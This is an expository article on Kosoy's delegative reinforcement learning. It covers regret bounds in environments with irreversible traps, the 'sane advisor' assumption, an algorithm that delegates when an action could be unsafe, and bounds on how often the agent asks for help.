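# Regret and delegation-rate bounds for reinforcement learners that can ask an advisor

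## Traps, regret and the option of asking an advisor

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an unknown environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour based on what it has seen. Theorists often judge the agent by its regret, which is the difference between the reward it collects and the reward that the best possible behaviour would have collected. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent may let an outside advisor choose the action on any step. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for this setting that holds even when some mistakes are permanent. Most earlier regret bounds either assume that no mistake is permanent or do not count the lasting damage.

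### Value, discount and regret

The setting is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions made one step at a time. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions $A$, an initial state $s_0$, and transition probabilities $T(t \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $t$. "Markov" means that this chance depends on nothing earlier than the current state. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and the agent collects $R(s)$ on every step it spends in $s$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the current state alone, but a learner's policy must also depend on the history, because otherwise past observations couldn't change what the agent does.

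Later rewards count for less. With a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $k$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^k$. The weights add up to $n = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter: 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.9999$. The value of a state is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect from there, divided by $n$ so that it lies between 0 and 1:

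$$V(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,s}[R(s_k)].$$

A companion quantity gives the value of taking action $a$ first and behaving optimally afterwards:

$$Q(s,a,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)R(s) + \gamma\sum_{t}T(t\mid s,a)\,V(t,\gamma).$$

The regret of a policy, in normalised form, is $V(s_0,\gamma)$ minus the expected utility the policy achieves on the same scale. It lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying it by $n$ gives total regret. If total regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than $n$, normalised regret goes to zero, and the agent has in this sense learned its environment.

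Kosoy's paper uses both normalised and total regret. A normalised regret of order $n^{-1/4}$ is the same as a total regret of order $n^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, the loss is 0.1 per step and 1,000 in total at $n = 10{,}000$, and 0.01 per step and a million in total at $n = 10^8$, so the total grows even as the average shrinks. Letting $\gamma$ go to 1 means comparing a series of agents, each built for its own $\gamma$, rather than running one agent for longer.

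### Which mistakes are permanent

To separate permanent mistakes from temporary ones, Kosoy considers how value changes as the agent becomes more patient. Let $V^0(s)$ and $Q^0(s,a)$ be the limits of $V(s,\gamma)$ and $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ as $\gamma$ goes to 1. These limits always exist when there are finitely many states and actions. The immediate reward has weight $1-\gamma$, so it vanishes in the limit, and $Q^0(s,a)$ is the expected value of $V^0$ at the next state after taking $a$ in $s$.

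An action is safe in state $s$ if it maximises $Q^0(s,a)$, or equivalently if it leaves expected long-run value unchanged; an unsafe action lowers it. A trap is a state that, once entered, permanently lowers the value the agent can reach. An agent that moves from a state with $V^0 = 0.9$ to one with $V^0 = 0.4$ loses about half a unit of reward per step from then on, or about $n/2$ over $n$ steps, and no later actions can make that loss sublinear.

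Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs and 0 while it is idle, and restarting it takes one step. Pressing "stop" by mistake moves the machine to the idle state, which has value $\gamma$, while the running state has value 1. Both values tend to 1 as $\gamma \to 1$, so "stop" is a safe action in Kosoy's sense. The mistake reduces normalised value by $\gamma(1-\gamma)$, or about one step's reward in total, however large $n$ is. The loss from such a mistake depends on how fast a state's value changes with $\gamma$ (here the rate is 1 for the idle state). The largest such rate, averaged over the environments that the agent considers possible, is the recoverable-error cost $\tau$.

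"Safe" therefore refers only to expected value. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, with equal chances, and the only alternative leads to a certain reward of 0.4 forever. The gamble has the higher $Q^0$, so it is the safe action and the alternative is unsafe. Readers from safety engineering may find this odd, but it follows from treating the reward function as a full account of what matters.

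The best action in a state can depend on the discount, because an impatient agent takes a quick reward where a patient one would invest. In a finite MDP, however, the set of optimal actions in each state is the same for every $\gamma$ between some threshold $\gamma_M < 1$ and 1. These actions are called Blackwell-optimal, or long-run optimal. All of them are safe, but a safe action need not be optimal, as the "stop" button example shows.

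### Why an unaided agent cannot rule traps out

Kosoy's impossibility proof uses two states and two actions. State $s_1$ gives a reward of 1 per step and state $s_2$ gives 0. In the first environment, action $a$ keeps the agent in $s_1$, and action $b$ moves it to $s_2$, which it can never leave. The second environment is identical except that $a$ and $b$ swap roles. The agent starts in $s_1$ and does not know which environment it is in.

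For any algorithm, let $p$ be the probability that it chooses $a$ on the first step. The agent has seen only $s_1$, so $p$ is the same in both environments. In the first environment, the agent falls into $s_2$ on that step with probability $1-p$. It then gets the reward for the first step and nothing afterwards, so its utility is $1-\gamma$. The optimal utility is 1, so its regret is $\gamma$. Regret in the first environment is therefore at least $(1-p)\gamma$, and by the same reasoning regret in the second is at least $p\gamma$. These bounds add up to $\gamma$, so regret is at least $\gamma/2$ in one of the two environments. Total regret there is at least $\gamma n/2 = (n-1)/2$, which is linear in the horizon.

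The argument holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computation, knows both candidate environments fully and can randomize. The lowest worst-case regret comes from choosing the first action with a fair coin and repeating it forever if the agent survives, which gives a regret of exactly $\gamma/2$ in each environment. The first step reveals which environment the agent is in, but half the time it also puts the agent in the trap $s_2$.

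Refusing to gamble does not help either. Suppose the starting state gives reward 1/2 and the agent has three actions there. One stays in that state, one leads to reward 1 forever, and one leads to reward 0 forever. As before, the agent does not know which of the last two is which. It receives 1/2 per step if it stays, and 1/2 per step on average over the two environments if it gambles, so every policy has an average regret of $\gamma/2$. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the basic two-action version the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which it is safe neither to try an untried action nor to neglect it.

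Kosoy gave the general condition behind these examples in an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If the same action is a trap in some environments and necessary for high value in others, and no observation can distinguish them beforehand, then no agent can guarantee near-optimal performance in all of them. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, had already identified traps as what makes learning by acting hard, as opposed to learning by watching, where a wrong prediction does not change the environment.

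### The usual escapes

Many theorists assume that the environment has no traps. A well-known version of this assumption, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, is that the MDP has a finite diameter. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time needed to get from any state to any other, using the quickest policy for that pair. Their algorithm has a total regret of at most about $D|S|\sqrt{|A|\,t}$ after $t$ undiscounted steps, up to logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The bound depends on $D$ because an exploring agent may wander into a bad region and need about $D$ steps to get out, losing up to $D$ in reward. Auer and colleagues remark that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds against an optimal policy. In Kosoy's two-state example, no policy leads from $s_2$ back to $s_1$,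 so $D$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Weaker forms of the assumption do not require that the agent can revisit every state. Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, the agent can still achieve the best long-run average reward. For any countable family of such environments, they construct a policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best infinitely often. To make the average converge to the optimum, they also require fast recovery. After $k$ bad actions, the agent must be able to catch up with an agent that made none, except for a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. These results apply well beyond MDPs, but they still rule out traps.

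The other way to avoid linear regret from traps is to divide time into episodes. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) uses episodes of the same fixed length, each starting in a state drawn afresh from a fixed distribution. Regret is the sum of the shortfalls in each episode. An agent that falls into a trap then loses at most the reward from the rest of that episode. In the two-state example with episodes of 100 steps, the agent loses at most 99 once, starts again in $s_1$, and makes no mistakes after that. Its regret is bounded by a constant instead of growing linearly, because the reset takes it out of the trap.

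Sometimes only the benchmark is reset between episodes, not the environment. Each new episode compares the agent with an optimal policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that falls into $s_2$ on its first step then has zero regret in every later episode, since no policy can earn anything from $s_2$. Its total regret is bounded even though it loses almost all the reward it could have earned. Plaut and colleagues describe this as regret relative to prior errors. Auer and colleagues had made the same distinction, noting that an earlier analysis measured regret along the learner's own path, while they wanted to measure it along the path the optimal policy would have taken. Kosoy makes the stronger criticism that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in this forgiving sense, over general enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because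 they explore by trying things at random.

These assumptions are harmless for a game or a good simulator, and they have supported a large and useful theory. They fail in the cases Kosoy has in mind, such as a spacecraft, a surgical operation or a rescue, when no simulation is close enough to the physical world to train in. The agent then gets only one run, and its performance has to be compared with the best that anyone could have done from the start.

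### Delegation

If no algorithm can find out unaided which actions are traps, that knowledge must come from outside the algorithm. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can perform, somebody already has the knowledge, and the difficulty is transferring it to the machine. One way is to write it down as a formal specification. Plaut and colleagues list work of this kind, in which the agent knows the exact safety constraint in advance or starts with a fully safe policy. But much of what people know about avoiding disaster is partly intuitive and hard to write down, so keeping a person available during learning is an attractive alternative.

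The idea of a learner that asks for help goes back at least to Clouse's University of Massachusetts Amherst dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996, though Kosoy dates it to 1997). Clouse tried two rules for when to ask. One spread requests evenly over training, and the other made a request when the estimated values of the available actions were close together. Kosoy added a regret bound, the first for such a setting as far as Kosoy knew. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported the work, and its announcement, *New paper* (2019), described the larger aim as a theory of learning systems with a human in the loop and formal guarantees of performance, including safety.

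Formally, the agent gets one extra action, $\bot$. When it takes an ordinary action $a$, the environment responds as usual. When it takes $\bot$, the advisor picks an action $b$ from $A$, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the environment moves as if the agent had taken $b$. The agent observes $b$ and the new state only after this happens, so it cannot overrule the advisor.

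When the learner delegates, the advisor picks an action the learner could have taken itself, so delegation does not raise the maximum achievable reward. The benchmark for regret is therefore still the optimal policy of the original MDP, and matching the advisor does not guarantee low regret. Delegating lowers reward only to the extent that the advisor chooses worse than an optimal policy would. Kosoy counts delegations separately from regret.

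### The sane advisor

An advisor who might blunder into traps would be of little use, so Kosoy needs an assumption about quality. The 2017 post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* introduced it, and the 2019 paper gives it the following form. For a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, an advisor is $\varepsilon$-sane for an MDP if, in every state, two things hold:

- every action that the advisor takes with positive probability is safe;
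- some Blackwell-optimal action has a probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

The second condition is mild. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the advisor can take safe but suboptimal actions on nearly 99 steps out of 100. A bandit is a problem in which actions have no lasting consequences, so every action is safe. If a bandit has ten actions, one with a reward of 1 and the others with a reward of 0, an advisor who picks at random is $\varepsilon$-sane for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/10. An agent that always delegates to this advisor receives 0.1 per step on average, and its normalised regret stays at 0.9. Kosoy uses the bandit to show that permanent delegation does not solve the problem, because a good agent must end up better than its advisor.

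The first condition is strict: an advisor who chooses a fatal action even once in a million steps is not $\varepsilon$-sane for any $\varepsilon$. It also applies in every state, including those the advisor would never have entered alone. Kosoy conceded in the 2017 post that this is unrealistic for human advisors, because it presupposes someone who can already avoid every catastrophe. Still, some assumption has to supply the knowledge the system lacks, and here this condition does so.

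In the first environment of the two-state example, only $a$ is safe in $s_1$, so a sane advisor always takes $a$ there. In the second, a sane advisor always takes $b$. The agent delegates once, and if it sees $a$, it can exclude the second environment and play $a$ on its own from then on with no regret. This single delegation avoids a loss of $(n-1)/2$. The agent must see the advisor's action, because the next state is $s_1$ in both environments. If it observed only the state, it would learn nothing and would have to keep delegating forever.

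In the general problem, the agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis pairs transition probabilities with the behaviour of an advisor who is $\varepsilon$-sane for the resulting environment. The agent knows the states, actions and reward function, which are the same under every hypothesis. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, Kosoy constructs an agent whose normalised regret is at most of order $n^{-1/4}$ under every hypothesis, so its total regret is at most of order $n^{3/4}$. With high probability, this agent delegates only on the order of $n^{1/4}$ times, so its delegation rate (delegations divided by $n$) falls as $n^{-3/4}$.

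## How the agent decides when to delegate

The agent in Kosoy's proof acts as if one of its hypotheses were true, but before each action it checks whether the action might be unsafe under any other hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, it delegates. Acting on one hypothesis at a time is an established way to explore. Kosoy added the safety check and a rule for dropping unlikely hypotheses.

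### Posterior sampling

The established method is posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling. The agent starts with a prior, which gives each candidate environment a probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. The updated probabilities form the posterior, or the agent's belief. The agent draws one candidate at random according to its belief, behaves optimally for that candidate for a while, and then draws again. It therefore relies on a candidate with a probability of 30% about 30% of the time, and tests the candidate by doing so.

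*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) credits Strens with first proposing posterior sampling for reinforcement learning in 2000. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) gave an early regret bound. Its agent draws one MDP at the start of each episode and follows that MDP's optimal policy until the episode ends. The agent's expected regret after $t$ steps is at most of order $H|S|\sqrt{|A|\,t}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proved that the unmodified method is minimax-optimal in episodic problems with finitely many states and actions. This means that under the worst prior, no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly with the number of episodes,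 again up to logarithmic factors.

All these results rely on episodes. In the two-state example with swapped actions, plain posterior sampling draws one of two equally likely environments and takes the action that is optimal there, which is equivalent to the coin toss in the impossibility proof.

### The algorithm step by step

Let $v_k(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the advisor takes action $a$ in state $s$ under hypothesis $k$, and let $P_k(t\mid s,a)$ be the probability that this action leads to state $t$ under the same hypothesis. The letter $T$ now stands for the planning interval. Before the run starts, the agent computes a policy $\pi_k$ for each hypothesis. In every state, $\pi_k$ picks a long-run optimal action that the advisor takes with probability above $\varepsilon$ under hypothesis $k$. The second condition of $\varepsilon$-sanity guarantees that such an action exists.

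The belief starts at $1/N$ for each of the $N$ hypotheses. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis $j$ from the current belief, to follow for the next $T$ steps.
2. In the current state $s$, look up the proposed action $\pi_j(s)$.
3. For every hypothesis $k$ that still has positive probability, check that $v_k(\pi_j(s)\mid s)$ is above zero.
4. Take the proposed action if it passes under all of them. Delegate if it fails under even one.
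5. Observe the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action. Update the belief by Bayes' rule.
6. Set the probability of every hypothesis below the discard threshold $\eta$ to zero, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
7. Go back to step 2, or to step 1 if $T$ steps have passed.

In step 5, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the observation, and then rescales. If the agent took $a$ itself and reached state $t$, the factor for hypothesis $k$ is $P_k(t\mid s,a)$. If it delegated and the advisor took $b$, the factor is

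$$v_k(b\mid s)\,P_k(t\mid s,b).$$

A delegation thus gives two pieces of evidence, the advisor's choice and its result, while an ordinary step gives only the result.

In step 3, the agent doesn't consult the advisor and only looks up what its hypotheses predict. It may take an action that it has never seen the advisor take in that state. Suppose a building has a hundred rooms with two levers each, and the agent's two hypotheses are that the left lever is fatal in every room, or that the right lever is. After delegating once, the agent can choose a lever in every other room by itself.

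If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following before the interval ends, it has no proposed action until it draws a new hypothesis in the next interval. For the remaining steps, it takes an arbitrary action from those the advisor might take under every surviving hypothesis, and it delegates if there are none. The agent may therefore act safely but poorly until the interval ends. This happens in at most $N-1$ intervals, because at least one hypothesis survives and the agent can drop each of the others only once.

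An intermediate version of the proof, *More precise regret bound for DRL* (delegative reinforcement learning), used a more complicated rule. After dropping a hypothesis, the agent kept using that hypothesis's recommendations until the interval ended, subject to the safety test. The agent also dropped a hypothesis if the safety routine refused to carry out one of its recommendations. In the 2019 version, whether the agent drops a hypothesis depends only on the hypothesis's probability.

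### Why the test looks at the advisor's behaviour

A sane advisor takes only safe actions, so any action the advisor might take under hypothesis $k$ is safe under $k$. If the agent hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis, then any action the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis is safe in the real environment. The agent doesn't have to work out why the advisor avoids the other actions.

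The test depends on an exact zero. An action that the advisor takes once in a billion steps passes, because a sane advisor never takes an unsafe action even that rarely. People who fit statistical models to human behaviour often give every action a small positive probability, to be on the safe side. With hypotheses like that, every action would pass and the test would protect against nothing. (They would also violate the sanity assumption, so Kosoy's theorem would not cover them.)

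When an action fails the test, delegating also gives the agent information. Under the hypothesis the agent is following, the advisor takes the proposed action with probability above $\varepsilon$, but under at least one other surviving hypothesis the advisor never takes it. Both hypotheses have probability at least $\eta$. Watching the advisor therefore helps the agent tell them apart, at least on average, which limits the number of delegations.

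In Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent delegates when the expected long-run loss from acting alone is too high. This test works if the advisor's choices reflect how much value each action loses, as they do for a "soft maximizer", which takes better actions more often. It would work badly with an advisor who is merely sane, such as one who picks at random in the bandit with ten safe actions. The agent's expected loss is high while it doesn't know which action is best, but the advisor's choices don't help because the advisor behaves identically under every hypothesis. All ten actions pass the 2019 test, so the agent tries them itself by ordinary posterior sampling.

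The agent could also test only whether an action is safe, which it can compute under each hypothesis from the transition probabilities. In the finite setting of the 2019 paper, this test would keep the agent out of traps just as well. It would also be less strict, because there may be safe actions that the advisor never takes.

The advisor's behaviour is more useful when the rewards can be unreliable. Both earlier posts allow for corrupt states, such as those where someone has manipulated the advisor or sabotaged the advice channel. An agent that compared predicted rewards might rate such a state very highly. In *More precise regret bound for DRL*, a sane advisor in an uncorrupted state takes only actions certain to lead to another uncorrupted state. The same check on the advisor's behaviour therefore keeps the agent away from corruption as well as traps.

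### Two examples

In the two-state example, the belief starts at (1/2, 1/2). If the agent draws the first environment, it proposes $a$, which fails because the advisor never takes $a$ in the second environment. If it draws the second, it proposes $b$, which fails in the same way. So the agent delegates on its first step whichever environment it draws.

Suppose the first environment is the true one. The advisor takes $a$, which has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, so the belief moves to (1, 0). If the agent had drawn the second hypothesis, that hypothesis is now ruled out. The agent then looks for an action that the advisor might take under the first hypothesis, finds $a$, and takes it until the interval ends. From the next interval on, it always draws the true hypothesis.

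Advisors are less informative when they mostly do something harmless. Suppose there are three states: an ordinary one with a reward of 1/2, a good one with a reward of 1, and a ruined one with a reward of 0, which the agent can never leave. In the ordinary and good states there are three actions. Action $a$ leads to the ordinary state. Of $b$ and $c$, one leads to the good state and the other to the ruined state, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Action $a$ is safe, because the agent can still reach the good state afterwards, but each use of it costs 1/2 in reward. The advisor knows the right action but takes it only one time in ten:

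| Hypothesis | Advisor takes $a$ | Advisor takes $b$ | Advisor takes $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ($b$ is excellent, $c$ is a trap) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C ($c$ is excellent, $b$ is a trap) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

This advisor is $\varepsilon$-sane for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. The belief starts at (1/2, 1/2). If the agent draws B, it delegates because it proposes $b$, which the advisor never takes under C. The agent also delegates if it draws C, since it then proposes $c$, which the advisor never takes under B.

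Nine times in ten, the advisor takes $a$. This has probability 0.9 under both hypotheses and leads to the ordinary state under both, so the new probability of B is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.9}=0.5.$$

The agent has learned nothing, so it keeps delegating until the advisor takes $b$ or $c$. If B is true, that action is $b$, which has probability 0.1 under B and 0 under C, so the belief becomes (1, 0).

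Each delegation resolves the agent's uncertainty with probability 0.1, so the agent needs 10 delegations on average, though about 12% of runs need more than 20. The advisor takes $a$ an average of nine times before the uncertainty is resolved, which reduces total reward by 4.5. These figures don't depend on the horizon, as long as it is much longer than the time needed to resolve the uncertainty. The average delegation rate therefore falls from 0.01 at $n = 1{,}000$ to 0.00001 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$.

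If the agent was following C when the advisor took $b$, both $a$ and $b$ now pass under the surviving hypothesis B, and the agent may take either. If it takes $a$, it loses another 1/2 per step until the interval ends.

The agent never proposes $a$, even though $a$ would pass the test from the start, because $a$ isn't optimal under either hypothesis. If the agent fell back on $a$ whenever its proposed action failed the test, it would be safe but would never learn which of $b$ and $c$ was excellent. It would earn 1/2 per step, for a total regret of about $n/2$. When it delegates instead, it usually earns the same 1/2, but it has a one-in-ten chance of learning which action is excellent.

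### Dropping hypotheses as a calculated risk

In both examples a single observation ruled out the false hypothesis completely, but often the evidence only makes a hypothesis less and less likely. Without the threshold $\eta$, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could still make the agent delegate. By dropping such hypotheses, the agent accepts a small chance of taking an unsafe action, which Kosoy calls taking "calculated risks".

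A small change to the three-action example shows the risk. Hypothesis B stays the same, but under C the advisor now takes $a$ with probability 0.8 and $c$ with probability 0.2. Each time the advisor takes $a$, the odds in favour of B rise by a factor of $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the probability of C falls below the threshold after 40 such observations in a row. The agent then drops C and takes $b$ by itself, although it has never seen the advisor take $b$.

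The agent avoids further delegations if B is true, but enters the trap if C is true. Under C, the chance that the advisor takes $a$ 40 times in a row is $0.8^{40}$, or about 1 in 7,500. With both hypotheses equally likely at the start, the overall chance of entering the trap this way is about 1 in 15,000.

Kosoy's general limit is looser. The agent drops hypotheses at most $N-1$ times, and each time there is at most an $\eta$ chance that the true hypothesis has a probability below $\eta$. Averaged over which hypothesis is true, the chance of ever dropping the true one is therefore at most $\eta(N-1)$. With 10 hypotheses and $\eta = 0.001$, this limit is 0.9%.

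Once the agent has dropped the true hypothesis, the safety test no longer guarantees anything, because it covers only false hypotheses. The agent may then observe something impossible under all of them, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Kosoy lets the agent do anything at that point, such as returning to the uniform belief. The threshold must be below $1/N$, because otherwise the agent could drop all its hypotheses at once.

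### What the agent must know and compute

Kosoy's algorithm is not "anytime", meaning that it can't run unless the horizon is known in advance. The user must choose $\eta$ and $T$ for a known discount $\gamma$, with a smaller $\eta$ and a longer $T$ for a longer horizon.

The modified three-action example shows why $\eta$ should not be fixed. With $\eta = 0.01$, the agent ends up in the trap about once in 15,000 runs, however long the horizon $n$, and loses nearly all of its reward when it does. Its expected loss from the trap is therefore about $n/15{,}000$, or roughly 6,600 at $n = 10^8$. With $\eta = 0.0001$, the agent waits for 79 observations of $a$ in a row, and the expected loss at that horizon falls to about 1. An agent with more future reward at stake has to be more cautious, which means delegating more at the start.

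*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* already let the policy depend on the discount, and gave a further reason for this that applies outside finite MDPs. In some environments, even an agent that knows the environment completely can achieve sublinear regret only by using different policies for different discounts. In a finite MDP, the long-run optimal actions are the same for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1, so this difficulty doesn't arise. The policy there depends on $\gamma$ because the agent still has to learn about the environment.

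The agent also needs its full list of hypotheses in advance. With 100 states and 10 actions, each hypothesis consists of 100,000 transition probabilities and 1,000 probabilities for the advisor's actions. The agent must find a long-run optimal policy for each hypothesis. On every step, it goes through the surviving hypotheses twice, once to run the safety test and once to update its belief.

Plain posterior sampling takes less computation. Goo and Hong point out that, given a draw from the posterior, the agent solves only one known MDP per episode, although computing the posterior exactly can be hard for a general prior. In Kosoy's algorithm, the posterior is easy to compute since the list of hypotheses is finite, but a few draws are not enough for the safety test because they could miss the one hypothesis under which the proposed action is fatal.

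This is manageable for a few thousand hypotheses, but the list grows quickly when an agent is unsure about several things independently. If a building has 30 rooms with two levers each, and in each room either lever could be the fatal one, there are $2^{30}$ hypotheses, more than a billion.

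## How many actions are delegated

The agent delegates when its proposed action fails the safety test, or when it has no proposal and no action passes. Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by showing that each one reduces the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true by at least a certain amount on average. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't delegate very often.

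### Measuring what the agent learns

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the agent gives hypothesis $k$ probability $p_k$, the entropy of its belief is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

This entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when all $N$ hypotheses are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a uniform belief over 10 hypotheses has an entropy of 2.30 nats.

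Let $\theta$ be the true hypothesis, which the agent doesn't know, and let $X$ be the action the advisor is about to take. The mutual information $I(\theta;X)$ is the average amount by which seeing $X$ lowers the entropy of the agent's belief about $\theta$. A single surprising observation can raise the entropy, for example by making a hypothesis that the agent had almost ruled out more probable, but on average the entropy never increases.

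In the three-action example, the advisor takes the harmless action $a$ nine times in ten under both hypotheses, and otherwise takes $b$ under B and $c$ under C. The entropy starts at $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. A delegation leaves it unchanged with probability 0.9 and reduces it to 0 with probability 0.1, so the average reduction is 0.0693 nats. Dividing 0.693 by 0.0693 gives 10, which is the average number of delegations.

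There is another way to write mutual information, and the proof depends on it. Let $\bar v$ be the agent's overall prediction of the advisor's action, averaged over its belief. Then

$$I(\theta;X)=\sum_k p_k\, D(v_k\,\|\,\bar v),\qquad D(v\,\|\,w)=\sum_a v(a)\ln\frac{v(a)}{w(a)}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A delegation is therefore informative if some hypotheses with a reasonable share of the belief disagree with the average prediction.

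The information gained from a delegation depends heavily on how probability is split between the hypotheses. In the modified example, the advisor takes $a$ with probability 0.9 under B and 0.8 under C. A delegation provides 0.105 nats of information when B and C are equally likely, but only 0.010 nats when B has a probability of 99%. Without the discard threshold $\eta$, C's probability could become arbitrarily small, and so could the information from a delegation, so this argument would not limit the number of delegations.

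### The smallest possible gain

Kosoy's lemma is that every delegation the algorithm makes has

$$I(\theta;X)\;\ge\;\eta\,\ln\!\left(1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{\frac1\varepsilon-1}\right),$$

provided that $\varepsilon$ is below $1/|A|$. The logarithm looks awkward but is close to $\varepsilon/e$, or about $0.37\varepsilon$, when $\varepsilon$ is small. The minimum gain is thus of order $\eta\varepsilon$.

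To illustrate the proof, take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, and consider only whether the advisor takes the proposed action. Ignoring the rest of the observation can only lose information. Two hypotheses, each with a probability of at least 0.01, make different predictions. The advisor takes the proposed action with a probability above 0.1 under the hypothesis the agent is following, but never takes it under the hypothesis that made the action fail the test, so the average prediction can't be close to both.

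Kosoy splits the possibilities at the point where the two disagreements are equally large, which here is an average prediction of 3.7%:

- If the average is above 3.7%, the hypothesis with probability zero is far from it. Its divergence is at least $\ln(1/(1-0.037)) = 0.038$.
- If the average is 3.7% or less, the hypothesis with a probability above 0.1 is far from it, and its divergence is also at least 0.038.

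Either way, a hypothesis with at least 1% of the belief has a divergence of at least 0.038, so the delegation is worth at least 0.01 × 0.038 = 0.00038 nats of information.

The agent may also delegate because it has dropped the hypothesis it was following and no action passes the test. There are fewer than 10 actions, since $\varepsilon < 1/|A|$, so the average prediction for at least one of them is above 10%. That action failed the test, so the advisor never takes it under some surviving hypothesis, and the divergence there is even larger.

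A delegation can provide this little information. Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to a hypothesis under which the advisor takes the proposed action one time in ten, and 1% to a hypothesis under which the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor then gives the agent an average of 0.00105 nats of information, less than three times the lemma's minimum. The advisor usually does something else, which is nearly as likely under one hypothesis as the other. When the advisor does take the proposed action, the agent only rules out a hypothesis it already thought improbable.

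### Dividing the uncertainty by the gain

The total information that the agent gains from delegating can't exceed the entropy it started with. If $D$ is now the number of delegations in the whole run, then

$$\mathbb{E}[D]\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\ln\!\left(1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{\frac1\varepsilon-1}\right)}=O\!\left(\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $N = 10$, the limit is 2.30 divided by 0.00038, or about 6,000 delegations. With 50 hypotheses it is only about 10,300, because the limit grows with the logarithm of $N$ if $\eta$ stays the same. The limit doesn't depend on the number of states, so an agent in a building with a million rooms has the same limit as one in a building with ten, if both have the same number of hypotheses.

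The proof does not count what the agent learns from steps it takes by itself. Those steps can only reduce the uncertainty left for delegations to resolve. The bound on delegations covers an endless run, but the proof does not determine when they happen. An agent that first reaches a distant part of its environment after a million steps may have to start asking the advisor again there.

The argument resembles one that Russo and Van Roy (2014) used in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* to bound the regret of ordinary posterior sampling. They showed that the total information an agent gains about which action is optimal can't exceed $H$, the entropy of its prior belief about the optimal action. If the squared expected regret on each step is at most $\Gamma$ times the information gained on that step, the total expected regret after $t$ steps is at most $\sqrt{\Gamma H t}$.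 For rewards between 0 and 1, this condition holds with $\Gamma$ equal to half the number of actions. With 10 actions, all equally likely to be the best, the bound is about 340 after 10,000 steps and 3,400 after a million.

That bound grows with time, while Kosoy's limit on delegations doesn't. An agent can keep making slightly bad choices from which it learns very little, and the small losses add up. Each delegation adds one to the count, but the agent learns at least the minimum amount in the lemma every time it delegates.

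Russo and Van Roy also emphasise that a bound based on entropy improves when the agent starts with useful knowledge, and the same is true here. If the agent correctly assigns 90% probability to one of the 10 hypotheses at the start and divides the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.54 nats instead of 2.30, and the limit falls from 6,000 delegations to about 1,400. This limit is an average over that prior, so the guarantee is weaker if the favoured hypothesis is false. Kosoy's theorem uses the uniform prior.

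### Why the theorem bounds a probability

When a hypothesis's probability falls below $\eta$, the agent sets it to zero. This step doesn't follow Bayes' rule, because the evidence may be strongly against the hypothesis but hasn't excluded it. The agent's belief therefore isn't always quite the correct posterior that the argument has assumed so far.

Kosoy handles this by first analysing an imaginary version of the problem, in which the agent receives a signal revealing the true hypothesis whenever that hypothesis's probability falls below $\eta$. If no signal arrives, the agent can infer that every hypothesis below $\eta$ is false and set its probability to zero. If the signal arrives, the agent knows the true hypothesis and never delegates again. The bound on $\mathbb{E}[D]$ holds in this imaginary version.

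The real agent gets no signal. Its run is the same as the imaginary one unless it drops the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$. After dropping it, the agent can delegate infinitely many times.

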